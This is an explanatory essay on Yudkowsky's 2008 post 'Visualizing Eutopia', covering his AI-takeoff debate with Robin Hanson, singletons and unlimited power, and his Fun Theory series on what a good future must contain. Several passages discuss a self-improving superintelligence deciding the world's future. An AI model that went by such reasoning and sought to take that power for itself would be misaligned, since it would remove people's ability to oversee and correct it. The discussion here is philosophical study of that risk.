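# Yudkowsky's "Visualizing Eutopia" (2008) and the problem of imagining a good post-Singularity future

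## The dispute with Robin Hanson that led to the post

"Visualizing Eutopia" is a short essay of 16 December 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He argues that anyone who hopes a very powerful AI will bring about a good future should first try to say what that future would be like. He published the essay on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The two had been arguing there for almost five weeks, and the essay is in large part a reply to Hanson.

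The Singularity here means the arrival of intelligence greater than human, after which human ability no longer limits what can happen. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose makers have specified its goals well enough to produce a good future. Hanson at first used "friendliness" for a different concern, the risk that one competitor would dominate all the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be stronger than every rival and still be Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. A eutopia (from the Greek for "good place") is a future that is actually good to live in, whereas a utopia may only sound good.

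In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Hanson came to the subject less directly. George Mason University's biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Neither man thought the future would look much like the present. On 12 December, during the debate, each posted a recommendation of cryonics, the practice of freezing people when doctors can do no more for them, in the hope that later technology can revive them.

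### The debate over a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it, or its makers, would decide the future for everyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, in which "foom" means such a burst of self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to make the next, and might go from below human level to far above it in under a week, though his argument would work equally well if this took two years. He pointed out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains yet are vastly more powerful, and that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. Hanson replied by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and observed that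 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He granted that the human mind has obvious flaws, but thought this did not show how easily anyone, human or machine, could find the remedies.

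### Hanson's frontier

If no single AI takes charge, many parties go on competing, and Hanson had already written about where he thought this could lead. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper on interstellar settlement, Hanson (1998) argued that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how settlers on the frontier behave, whatever their ancestors wanted. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) described the life that would result a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" here means tough and without luxuries.

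In the model, technology has stopped improving and is roughly equal for everyone. Usable matter and energy lie in "oases", such as stars, with near-empty space between them. Settlers send a seed to an oasis, where it grows an economy that launches new seeds toward oases further out when growth slows. Most seeds perish on the way, and on average one from each oasis survives to settle another. Settlers differ in temperament, and those who spend resources on comfort, art or leaving the oasis in decent condition fall behind. After many generations, the leading edge holds only the descendants of settlers who spread fastest by growing at full speed and neglecting what happened to the oasis afterwards.

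Hanson put the chance at 5 percent or more that his assumptions behind this picture would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. The settlers' lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals and most subsistence farmers, but he thought they could still contain value, nobility and happiness. He wrote that he could imagine better worlds and worse ones, so whether this one attracted or repelled him had to depend on the realistic alternatives.

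His model has one large exception, which bears directly on the dispute with Yudkowsky. If a strong and stable central government kept all settlers to much the same temperament for a million years, the race would never start, and if that temperament favoured slow settlement, settlement would be slow. The government would have to be in place early, because once enough fast-moving settlers of varied temperament have a head start, no threat or reward from the centre can reach them in time to matter.

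In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi later called the general worry an "evolutionary future," in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. Assadi lists three conditions that could in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Hanson's frontier already has the third, since even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with far fewer resources than they need to invade. But the settlers are racing for places that nobody yet holds, so this advantage doesn't stop the race, and only coordination would help in Hanson's scenario.

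Yudkowsky wanted something like Hanson's exception. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a superintelligence or a federated world government. When Hanson warned on 29 November against treating new technologies as winner-take-all total wars, Yudkowsky replied the next day that to him the future without a singleton was the obviously abhorrent one. He argued that if many parties can each attack any other, they spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights over the unclaimed universe, they race to use it up, and most of them degenerate into the replicators of Hanson's frontier.

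Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's view of values. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing under competitive pressure, as they always had. In a comment of 9 December, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson valued that would still come about in a world where almost nobody else valued it. If the answer was "nothing", he wrote, we should accept almost any risk to avoid that world. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, which need not be the universe he wanted. As an example of changed values he offered "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, who might be only mildly upset at dying when other recent copies of them lived on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not strike him as terrible. Part of the disagreement came from Yudkowsky hearing approval in what Hanson meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky had some excuse for this, since Hanson had now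 judged one feature of that future to be not terrible without saying what he would have preferred.

Hanson found Yudkowsky's plan alarming. He described it as the story of a few geniuses who build "a God to rule us all" and tell it what to love. Yudkowsky protested on 11 December that the programmers must not write their own values into the machine. The machine should instead work out what the whole human species would want on reflection, and act on the parts that cohere. He personally guessed that a good superintelligence would set up a world that runs by better rules, fade into the background, and disappear once people no longer needed it, but he said he was barred from programming even that. Hanson answered that wanting the world run by such a procedure was still Yudkowsky's own wish, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war against them.

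### "Not Taking Over the World"

In his reply to the charge on 15 December, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI does improve itself extremely fast, and its makers are skilled enough to choose its goals, it takes some work to find a way of *not* taking over the world. He therefore asks Hanson, if somebody walked up and granted him unlimited power, what he would do with it so as not to take over the world.

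Yudkowsky objects to the obvious answer, doing nothing, because inaction is also a choice once you could have acted. He quotes the argument, credited to Epicurus, that a god who is able but unwilling to prevent evil is malevolent. By this reasoning, someone who has the power and doesn't use it has decided that the sick will stay sick and the dying will die. But he adds that someone who does nothing for fear of destroying the world has done the right thing, that murderers remain responsible for their murders, and that calling inaction a takeover would stretch ordinary language. He claims only that doing nothing would not be the best use of the power.

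He then removes the usual excuses. A ruler with limited power can say he had to crush his enemies, or watch his subjects in case they rebelled. Nobody threatens you when you have unlimited power, so if you monitor or restrain people for your own protection, you are simply a tyrant who enjoys it. You also can't say you wanted to help but couldn't. The only excuse left for not helping is that you *shouldn't*, which is harder to establish.

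Yudkowsky also stipulates that the power has no side effects and works with complete precision, which closes off some subtler escapes:

- You cannot say that any intelligence will pursue its own interests, so that your AI will just be another party for humanity to trade with. You could have built a device with no experiences and no interests, one that simply gives you things.
- You cannot say that humanity has passed the torch to a successor. No successor exists unless you choose to create one, and then you must show that creating it was right.
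- You cannot say that a law protecting everyone's rights must also protect the right of "Fred the Deranged" to give himself electric shocks all day. You could protect everyone's rights except Fred's.

The last of these is the most uncomfortable. Many people defend a general right to self-determination at least partly because they think no authority could be trusted to make the exceptions well. Yudkowsky's stipulation rules out that argument, so anyone who still wants to leave Fred alone has to say that Fred's freedom matters in itself.

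Finally, Yudkowsky lifts the laws of physics. The holder of the power must deal in finite numbers but faces no other limit, which rules out two answers that sound ambitious. One is "more intelligence". Yudkowsky admits that he used to give this answer. He thought that being smart was good, so the best plan was to become as smart as the available hardware allowed, as quickly as possible. With endless hardware the plan has no end point, because you could always make your mind larger. He says that only then did he think to ask at what *rate* a mind should grow if its life is to go well.

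"More people" fails in the same way. If you create a quadrillion, why not a quintillion? If 3↑↑↑3, why not 3↑↑↑↑3? The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. For every finite population there is a larger one, so without a limit on resources there is no maximum to aim for. With limited resources, the maximum is as many people as the resources allow, and people can mistake the difficulty of reaching it for the whole problem. Yudkowsky thinks this is how they avoid asking what makes any one of those lives worth living.

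Yudkowsky says that if you still leave the decision to others, you are responsible for what they decide, and you should at least explain how this differs from doing nothing. He ends by asking Hanson to reveal his character by saying what he would do.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered in the comments with a scenario based on Tolkien. A dozen people of all races stand around the one ring of power, which sits on a pedestal, and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. If no deal were possible and somebody else was about to take the ring, Hanson would grab it if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that others might regard this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to them. He added that people tend to overestimate how likely this story is because it is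 very dramatic.

This was a considerable concession from someone who had just used the phrase "act of war" against Yudkowsky's project, but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it answered a different question. He had asked what Hanson would do with the ring already in his hand, not whether he would take it, and seeking advice only raised the question of what advice Hanson would give himself. Hanson then also conceded that he had no complaint about Yudkowsky's plans for such a ring and approved of somebody working on them. He worried that people who overrate the scenario would neglect other problems, and he made the same complaint about global warming, which he considered real and worthy of attention.

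Yudkowsky tried once more, asking what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen got the ring and Hanson were one of his advisers. Hanson replied that he would tell Cowen to make no sudden moves and to think very carefully before doing anything. He could not say what he would conclude after careful thought, because if he already knew, he would not need to do the thinking. He asked whether there was really no way to put the problem off until the ring appeared, and said that having an answer now for something so unlikely was "very expensive".

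By the end of the thread, Hanson and Yudkowsky no longer disagreed about whether it is wrong to take such power. They still disagreed about whether it is worth working out in advance what to do with it. Hanson's position follows from his side of the earlier debate, since someone who thinks a sudden takeover is improbable has good reason to spend little effort planning for one. That does not settle the question for people like Yudkowsky, who thought a takeover was likely and were trying to build the AI that would make it possible.

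### Between two series

"Visualizing Eutopia" appeared about twenty hours after "Not Taking Over the World" and starts from Hanson's reluctance to answer. On 17 December Yudkowsky published "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", the first post of Fun Theory, his series on what would make a very long, unthreatened life worth living.

LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Overcoming Bias and now hosts Yudkowsky's posts from that period, tags the post *Fun Theory*. Yudkowsky left it out of his own index to the Fun Theory sequence, which he posted on 25 January 2009. It is also missing from the 2013 book of the debate, where "Not Taking Over the World" is the last of the December exchanges on AI. The post links the debate to the sequence, since its problem comes from the argument with Hanson and the Fun Theory posts are Yudkowsky's attempt to solve it.

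## The argument for trying to picture a good future, and the objections to it

Yudkowsky opens "Visualizing Eutopia" with a passage from a sermon on Heaven by a Reverend Doctor George Hawes. Hawes describes a diamond city with gold streets, twelve gates, room for a hundred billion souls, and walls 396,000 times as high as the Great Wall of China. He gives its size as 15,000 miles square "or 6,000 miles around", though a square with 15,000-mile sides has a perimeter of 60,000 miles. He describes the walls at length but says almost nothing about what people do inside them.

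### Fear of a childish answer

Yudkowsky thinks people avoid describing a perfect future because they expect to sound like Hawes. He also compares them to apes who imagine having human intelligence and think only of how many more bananas they could get.

Yudkowsky finds it odd that people, himself included, struggle to describe their perfect universe. Most agents with a utility function, meaning a rule that ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them, should have little trouble doing so. At first he claimed that any superintelligence would inevitably do what was right, which left him with no moral responsibility for the result. Later he proposed various ways to make a superintelligence kind and let it decide what to do with the world. That was still his plan in 2008, but he had realized he was dodging the question. So he is fairly gentle with Hanson, who he says fled from it. He calls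 this common sense, because many people chase absolute power as if it were a coin in the street.

Two commenters defended simple answers. One said that Hawes's city, without the measurements and gold, is a city of honest people who need no locks, courts or police, and that this might come close to utopia for human beings. The other saw nothing wrong with the bananas and would order them first, but thought the trouble starts later, with the couple of slaves that utopian writers have promised even the humblest farmer.

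A hungry ape who asks for bananas is right to want them, and leaves out only what an ape cannot think of. Anyone who describes a good future should expect to leave things out too, but that is a poor reason not to try.

### Trusting a machine with a question you can't answer

Yudkowsky stopped dodging the question when he realised how hard it is to get a good answer out of a superintelligence if you have no idea how to answer yourself. His argument depends on distinguishing tedious questions from confusing ones. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers is tedious, since you know exactly how to do it but would rather a machine did, whereas "Why does anything exist in the first place?" is confusing. Yudkowsky argues that if you could write a program that you knew would answer a confusing question, you should at least be able to try the program's procedure yourself. He allows that some stage might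 take a septillion operations, but he finds that excuse suspicious for this kind of question. He compares someone who relies on it to an engineer who designs an arithmetic chip by abstract reasoning and never tries a sum. When he tried the question himself, he changed his mind in various ways, which he does not list.

Chess programs look like a counterexample, since IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than any of its programmers. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how we can expect someone to succeed without being able to predict their actions. He cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't guess which turns a friend will take to the airport, but still expects to arrive. In both cases,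 the observer knows the other person's goal and trusts their skill.

Chess programmers can state their goal exactly, because the rules define checkmate. They can also play the program against strong opponents and count its wins. They could even run its search by hand for a move or two. The number of positions keeps them from finding the best move, and Yudkowsky accepts that excuse.

A good future has no definition as exact as that of checkmate, and it can't be tested over a thousand games as a chess program can. A commenter named James raised this difficulty under another of Yudkowsky's posts. James wrote that builders who didn't know the rules of chess could have a machine learn them, but asked when they would bet their lives that it hadn't missed "something obscure but important."

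The chess case therefore narrows Yudkowsky's claim without refuting it. The builders of a superintelligence don't need to know the details of the best future, just as Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to know its moves. But they do need to recognise a bad result, as an engineer who has done some arithmetic can recognise when a chip adds incorrectly. They can't find out whether they are able to do this until they have examined some possible futures.

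Yudkowsky's own plan has a goal, to carry out what humanity would want on reflection, but nobody can tell by looking at a future whether it meets that goal. In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, croissanthology draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty, suggesting that if humans cannot spell out their values, leaving that job to AI looks increasingly like the only realistic option.

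A commenter named Joe Teicher thought unlimited power would make all this thinking unnecessary, because you could search through every possible action and pick the one whose consequences you liked most. Another commenter, Zubon, said this search would mean simulating all those worlds, with conscious beings living through the bad ones, and then erasing the worlds you rejected. Zubon wondered whether we are living in one of them. If Zubon is right about the search, even someone with unlimited computing power has to rule out some futures before simulating them, which requires already having an idea of what makes a life bad.

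Dagon, also in the comments, called the whole line of argument silly. Dagon argued that anyone who received unlimited power would gain so much foresight and self-knowledge that they would no longer be the same person, so their predictions today about what they would later want would be worth little. Dagon was at least 95 percent sure that this held for every human, including Hanson and Yudkowsky.

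One way around this is to imagine having a large sum of money instead. Yudkowsky had once asked readers what they would do with $10 trillion, and a commenter named Chris preferred that version. It keeps present technology and real trade-offs, and you can apply your answer to how you spend your days. Dagon's objection is also stronger against Yudkowsky's plan than against his question. The question is about what you want now, while the plan relies on what people would want if they knew far more. If those wants would bear no relation to your present ones, you have little reason to be governed by them.

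### Asking too little

Yudkowsky thought Hanson asked too little of the future. Hanson said he was only forecasting, yet he showed more revulsion at a Friendly AI than at the settlers of his hardscrapple frontier. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had never pictured any future in enough detail, because he always started from the compromises he thought he would have to make. Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to feel why a genie would be good to have if you haven't admitted to any unmet wishes, and that cryonics won't tempt you if you can't think of anything in the future worth seeing.

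Cryonics was an odd example to use on Hanson, who had recommended it four days earlier in "We Agree: Get Froze" (now in the postscript of the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection). He evidently thought the future was worth waking up for, although he had declined to describe a perfect one. People can want to see the future out of curiosity, or because they don't want to die.

Another reader doubted that anyone has to work out their wishes beforehand. This commenter suggested asking first for basic needs and very good security, which would leave plenty of time to think of other wishes. That is sensible advice if the genie will take further orders, but a machine that is already pursuing a badly chosen goal might not.

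Hanson again replied that a genie was too unlikely to justify working hard on his wishes. He argued that people should work out their preferences in most detail for the situations they think most likely, so if he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what was likely, they would naturally disagree about which situations to focus on.

A commenter named Marcello replied that one of Hanson's wishes might be easy enough to grant without a genie, and that Hanson couldn't know this until he had looked. Marcello said he had once answered parts of the question wrongly and lived by those answers for a while. He gave the example of someone who thinks the meaning of life is to move westward. If they study the land hundreds of miles to the west and find that they wouldn't like it, they should ask why they wanted to go west, and they may find that north is better.

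Phil, another commenter, replied that what you want the universe to look like in the long run has almost no bearing on how to live now, unless you spend your life planning the universe's future. Somebody objected that the long run consists of people's lives at many different times. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Phil's point, since you can know what makes a good afternoon without knowing how many people should exist in a million years. Hanson told Marcello that the only issue was a scenario's relative importance, and that he wasn't calling any scenario unworthy of thought.

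Carl Shulman pressed Hanson further, asking whether he really thought that singletons, taken together, were very unlikely. Anyone deciding whether to push for a competitive future instead would need at least a rough idea of which singletons might arise and how good each would be. Shulman also asked what would happen if competition produced minds whose lives Hanson himself would not think worth living. The frontier settlers might spread fastest by creating masses of slave-minds that cared only about following instructions.

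Hanson answered, "yes of course singletons are not very unlikely", and denied having made another claim that Shulman had attributed to him, about the value of minds built to care for rich humans. He did not respond to the point about slave-minds. He could still think a genie unlikely, because a world government is also a singleton. But his answer weakens his case for putting the question off. Shulman's argument doesn't depend on a genie. If you prefer competition to central control, you are already comparing the two, and you can't do that well if you have pictured only one of them.

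### How much information a wish contains

Yudkowsky also wanted to persuade Hanson that some good futures won't come about if people let things take their own course. He describes a choice between two extremes. By default, people lose control and end up with a null future, which has little or no value. The alternative is to steer with extreme precision through problems that look impossible.

His reason is that even the desires we call simple contain many bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If all outcomes are equally likely, each bit added to the description of what we want halves the share of outcomes that fit it, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky therefore argues that unless something pushes the future toward what people want, they probably won't get it. Someone with vague hopes won't notice how few outcomes would fulfill them. The philosopher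 William MacAskill later made a related case by multiplying together the many factors that have to go right for a future to be good.

An exchange in the comments shows how a simple wish becomes more elaborate as it meets objections. A commenter called nazgulnarsil wanted as much freedom as possible without violence, and believed that violence comes from scarcity, so holodecks and replicators would be enough. (In *Star Trek*, holodecks simulate any surroundings and replicators make any object.) Shulman pointed out that minds able to copy themselves digitally could bring scarcity back almost at once. Nazgulnarsil then proposed leaving for deep space in a solar-powered holodeck attached to an asteroid. Shulman replied that others would by then have enclosed the nearby stars to collect their light, and that there would be smarter and more powerful beings both ahead of nazgulnarsil and behind.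 Nazgulnarsil switched to a fission reactor and proposed travelling so close to the speed of light that no pursuer would find the chase worthwhile.

Commenting on Yudkowsky's index to the Fun Theory posts, Roko at first argued that a human mind can store only a finite amount of information about its preferences, and that a group can agree on even less. If so, granting people's common unmet wishes might produce only a "low grade utopia", differing from our world by only a small amount of information.

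Roko then began to doubt this and wrote out an ambitious wish: to understand all published science and mathematics, solve the outstanding problems of philosophy, know every major book and film, and fall in love with the most compatible person in the world. The wish was about 330 characters long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can mostly guess each letter from the ones before it. Roko therefore estimated that the wish contained about 330 bits, and compared that to specifying every pixel in a 20-by-20 black-and-white grid, which would actually take 400 bits.

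A target of 330 bits is already tiny, about one possibility in 2 × 10^99, but Roko suspected that the true figure was higher. A second wish, about 300 characters long, was for Bill Gates's wealth, ten mansions with ten swimming pools each, a private army and a car that does 5,000 miles an hour. Roko thought this one probably did contain only 300 bits. But counting characters gives the two wishes nearly the same score, so it can't explain why one seemed so much richer than the other.

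Shulman replied that the minimum message length of the wish would be much greater without the information "already built into English and our concepts". The minimum message length is the length of the shortest message that conveys the meaning, and it depends on what the receiver already knows. If you ask a librarian for *War and Peace*, the title's thirteen characters are enough to get you a novel of more than a million, because the library already has the book. Roko's 330 bits measure the information needed to pick this wish out from other English sentences. Yudkowsky's argument is about how small a share of possible futures would satisfy the wish, and you can learn very little about that from the length of a sentence.

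Roko accepted that human concepts act as "a big multiplier", but saw a drawback in using them. A wish built from ready-made concepts constrains the future more, while the person making it understands less about what they will get.

An AI that has learned human language can supply much of what the sentence leaves out. *Varieties of Doom*, a later essay on LessWrong, predicts that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent, and presents this as a correction to Bostrom. A commenter objected that Bostrom had already allowed for such understanding and had said that the core issue lay elsewhere. Better understanding makes it easier to tell an AI what we want, but an AI can understand a wish without aiming to grant it.

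Vladimir Nesov had a different objection to Roko's first argument. He argued that people might have a description of what is good whose consequences are far too detailed for them to imagine, just as a short formula for pi determines the ten-thousandth digit even if the person who wrote it down could never calculate it.

Roko answered that the later digits of pi hardly change its value. Roko also argued that a feature of the future doesn't really come from your preferences if a slight difference in your hormone levels when you made the wish would have changed it. Nesov replied that computing more digits does not add more noise, and that each digit might stand for a moment in time, with later moments mattering as much as earlier ones. If Roko is right, a rough aim secures most of the value, whereas on Nesov's view people can keep losing value for as long as the future lasts. Neither had a way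 to show which view fits human preferences.

In the comments on "Visualizing Eutopia", Aron argued that nobody has ever steered the future precisely in Yudkowsky's sense, yet the present is not worthless. Hanson expected this pattern to continue, while Yudkowsky predicted a break with precedent based on abstractions that Hanson considered untested. Aron wrote that calling the default "loss of control" begged the question. Another commenter, Ben, replied that humanity is only now becoming able to steer toward a really bad or a really good place. He added that the Neanderthals probably also looked forward to a stable future of hunting and gathering.

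History is weaker evidence than Aron supposed, because large numbers of people with ordinary human desires were always steering events in directions that suited them. Yudkowsky's comparison to shooting blindfolded fits a future in which the steering is done by machines with other goals, or by settlers whom competition has selected only for speed. This part of his argument therefore depends on the earlier debate about AI and competition. Someone who expects humans to keep doing most of the steering has little reason to expect a null future, however many bits a wish contains.

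### Hanson's later doubts

In 2008 Hanson mainly objected to the effort of planning for something unlikely. He gave a different reason for doubt in *Utopia*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he presents with the philosopher Agnes Callard. The directory Podm8 dates the episode to 29 December 2022.

Callard begins with the philosopher William James, who visited a planned community near Chautauqua, New York, for a day and enjoyed it so much that he stayed a week. It had lectures, athletics and soda fountains, and no poverty or crime. When he left, he was surprised to feel relief and a longing for something savage, even a massacre. Hanson concludes that if people keep imagining what they want in more detail and then finding that they don't want it, they know much less about their wants than they think. He suggests that they have hidden motives, and that they blame their unhappiness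 on not getting what they say they want until they get it and briefly notice that they wanted something else.

Callard doubts that hidden motives are the whole explanation. James knew that Chautauqua lacked struggle, but she thinks he would have liked it no better if its planners had made everyone spend an hour a day climbing out of a pit. Hanson agrees that such a struggle would feel fake. He suggests that people in rich countries may already add needless effort to their lives, such as extra years of school, and accept it because they pretend it is necessary. Callard also suggests that people may have no settled wants to discover.

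Hanson has two further reasons for distrusting visions of the future. First, people grow up in one world and find most others repugnant from a distance, so they hardly know which worlds they would like until they have lived in them. Callard gives the example of grief. People recoil from a world where nobody mourns and from one where everybody mourns for thirty years, and think the usual few months is about right. Second, we can compare goals for today fairly well, but we can't compare grand goals, just as we can't judge the relative sizes of distant objects. Hanson argues that we seldom plan even a whole lifetime, so what we say about planning a civilisation doesn't deserve much trust.

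These doubts count against Yudkowsky's argument more than the objection about cost did, because they apply even to someone who thinks a superintelligence is coming soon. They also count against Hanson's own alarm in 2008 at a world under a Friendly AI, which he too was judging from a distance. Still, he and Callard learned something by examining a utopia that failed. After considering the pit for a few minutes, Hanson could explain that it failed because people want the struggle to be the reason they get what they want.

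## What Fun Theory says a good future must contain

In "Visualizing Eutopia", Yudkowsky doesn't say what a good future should contain. He took up that question in his posts over the next six weeks. Some explain why earlier pictures of perfection put readers off, and the others describe what a very long life needs to stay worth living. On 26 January 2009 he condensed their advice into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might actually want to live.

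### Why imagined utopias put people off

Yudkowsky's first explanation, in "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", is that people picture the moment when they hear the good news. A tired, poor peasant will be delighted to learn that he never has to work again, but two months later he may be bored. Yudkowsky therefore recommends imagining an ordinary day for someone who has long lived in the new world. He adds that people fill their utopias with things they think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns in Heaven. A commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college thought this unfair, though the objection defends the Bible better than it defends the Reverend Hawes. The commenter wrote that the city in Revelation is symbolic, that its measurements stand for the twelve tribes and the twelve apostles, and that the hymns come earlier in the book, during the apocalypse.

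George Orwell had made a similar complaint in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* on 20 December 1943, writing as John Freeman. He thought Dickens made the Cratchits' Christmas dinner convincing because they had enough to eat for once, but that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. In his view, nobody wanted to live in the world without war, dirt or disease that H. G. Wells imagined. He described the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, as "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss" and seeming rather glad to die. He compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

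Yudkowsky quotes the remark about fuss with approval, but Orwell's conclusion goes against "Visualizing Eutopia". Orwell argued that socialists were really aiming at human brotherhood, and that although they could know the general direction, "detailed prophecy is not our business". He pointed out that people in 1943 could work for peace without being able to say what a peaceful world would be like. But those people expected to be around to correct the peace if it went wrong. Yudkowsky wanted more detail because he expected a machine to carry out the plan, possibly with no second attempt.

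In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky adds that a better world ought to frighten us. He thinks that if Benjamin Franklin arrived in the early 21st century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed and disgusted, partly by the improvements. Utopian writers leave this out because they want to show how comfortable life would be if everyone adopted their ideas.

When Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in a eutopia, he put in every arguably good idea that offended him. His invented world has no textbooks, and people there think it rude to discuss science in public, like giving away the ending of a film. Yudkowsky loved science as public knowledge, yet this world appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, which he decided he had designed to sound safe.

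A commenter asked how we know that the changes that would horrify Franklin are improvements, since Franklin may have reasoned better about morality than we do. Another replied that basic values have hardly changed since his time, and that moral progress mostly means dropping taboos that got in the way of those values. But a third pointed out that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their basic values. A picture of the future that contains nothing shocking is probably too cosy, but Yudkowsky grants that most possible changes are for the worse and that "I shock you therefore I'm right" is a bad argument.

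*Building Weirdtopia* turns the method into an exercise. Utopias and dystopias both confirm their author's politics, since a libertarian can describe free enterprise as paradise or regulation as hell and feel right either way. A weirdtopia is an arguably better world that offends its author's original views. Yudkowsky's example is public understanding of science. In his utopia, most people have the equivalent of a degree, everyone over nine understands Newtonian physics and evolution, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars. In the dystopia, people consider science boring or possibly treasonous, and the government bans stem cell research. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises, and study it in groups with fearsome initiation rituals. Someone you meet may know only very basic science but will have done revolutionary work in it, as will you,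 though you can't discuss it with each other.

The weirdtopia is arguably better because people get the pleasure of discovery, which textbooks take away. Its approach would be a terrible way to find new medicines, so it makes sense only where nobody depends on the results.

Yudkowsky left readers to invent weirdtopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind. One reader proposed a president chosen at random each year who never learns of the appointment, while officials note down anything that sounds like a decree and enact it later. Another imagined a society that looks down on wealth as a kind of cheating and admires people who can stay safe and comfortable by their wits. Only the second proposal gives a reason someone might prefer to live there. In his index to the series, Yudkowsky judged from the comments that the exercise "seems to have mostly failed". He also failed to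 invent another world that shocked him as much as the one without textbooks.

### Challenge and novelty

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky describes where a common prediction about the future would lead. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games. The games take effort, so people get programs to help with the difficult parts. Making the games easier would be simpler, so eventually everyone is staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He concludes that we should replace drudgery with better work, and that a long life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach.

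He makes an exception for goals like curing cancer. If you have worked on a cure for twenty years and an alien offers you one for thirty dollars, you should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the search. But a powerful enough helper can make the effort in any pursuit unnecessary. Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, takes an example from Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*. If a benevolent god can painlessly put all the wisdom you want into your head, studying in order to learn is "just masochism".

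Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he says that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to people who refuse to use the shortcut, so a good world would not offer every one. That means withholding something people would ask for. If they know about the withheld shortcut, they may feel about studying as Callard thought William James would have felt about climbing out of the pit.

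People might also do without challenge altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a varied form of wireheading, or producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. You could walk through the woods feeling the joy of your first child's birth mixed with Einstein's excitement at relativity, have a different mixture in the afternoon, and add a sense of meaning if you missed it. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of bliss because he doesn't want to become a passive object and cares whether the person he loves is real. A commenter named Kaj said that anyone who became a blissful blob, even briefly, would not want it to stop. Emile replied that if you replaced people's brains with jelly, they wouldn't object either. Emile is right that contentment afterwards proves little, so we are left with what people want beforehand, and several of Yudkowsky's readers said they wanted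 the bliss.

*Complex Novelty* is about Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can alter his own mind. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Now he makes table legs. He has finished 162,329 of them and has modified himself to find the work completely satisfying. Yudkowsky is horrified because the latest leg taught Peer nothing that the earlier ones hadn't.

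Learning is fun, but it leaves less that is new to learn. Your first Rubik's Cube can teach you general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, and your second teaches you much less. A smarter mind gets through such lessons faster, but it can also enjoy problems that a simpler one can't understand, as humans can enjoy a cube that a chimpanzee can't understand. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become more intelligent as they gain experience, fast enough to make use of what they have learned. He thinks the supply of new fun would then grow much faster than they could use it up. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, later examined which parts of this "fun space", the set of all activities that aren't boring, different kinds of mind can reach.

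Yudkowsky offers the Busy Beaver numbers as a hint that the supply of new things to discover never ends. Each is the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can compute them all, so each larger machine may have some new behaviour to discover. He calls this suggestive, not conclusive. A commenter doubted that the search would stay exciting, because once you know what it is like to find one such number, the next is only another example, and said they had the same problem with visiting churches.

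Other readers defended Peer. One argued that if he has wired himself to get the ultimate satisfaction from table legs, then he has it, and nothing Yudkowsky proposes would be more meaningful. Another knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed it. A third couldn't picture a utopia "where no one ever whittles", and was disturbed instead that Peer had altered himself to want this. The professor's example supports the third reader's view, since nobody finds his hobby horrifying even though the latest bow can't have taught him much. Yudkowsky's case for novelty is more convincing when applied to a whole life than to each activity in it.

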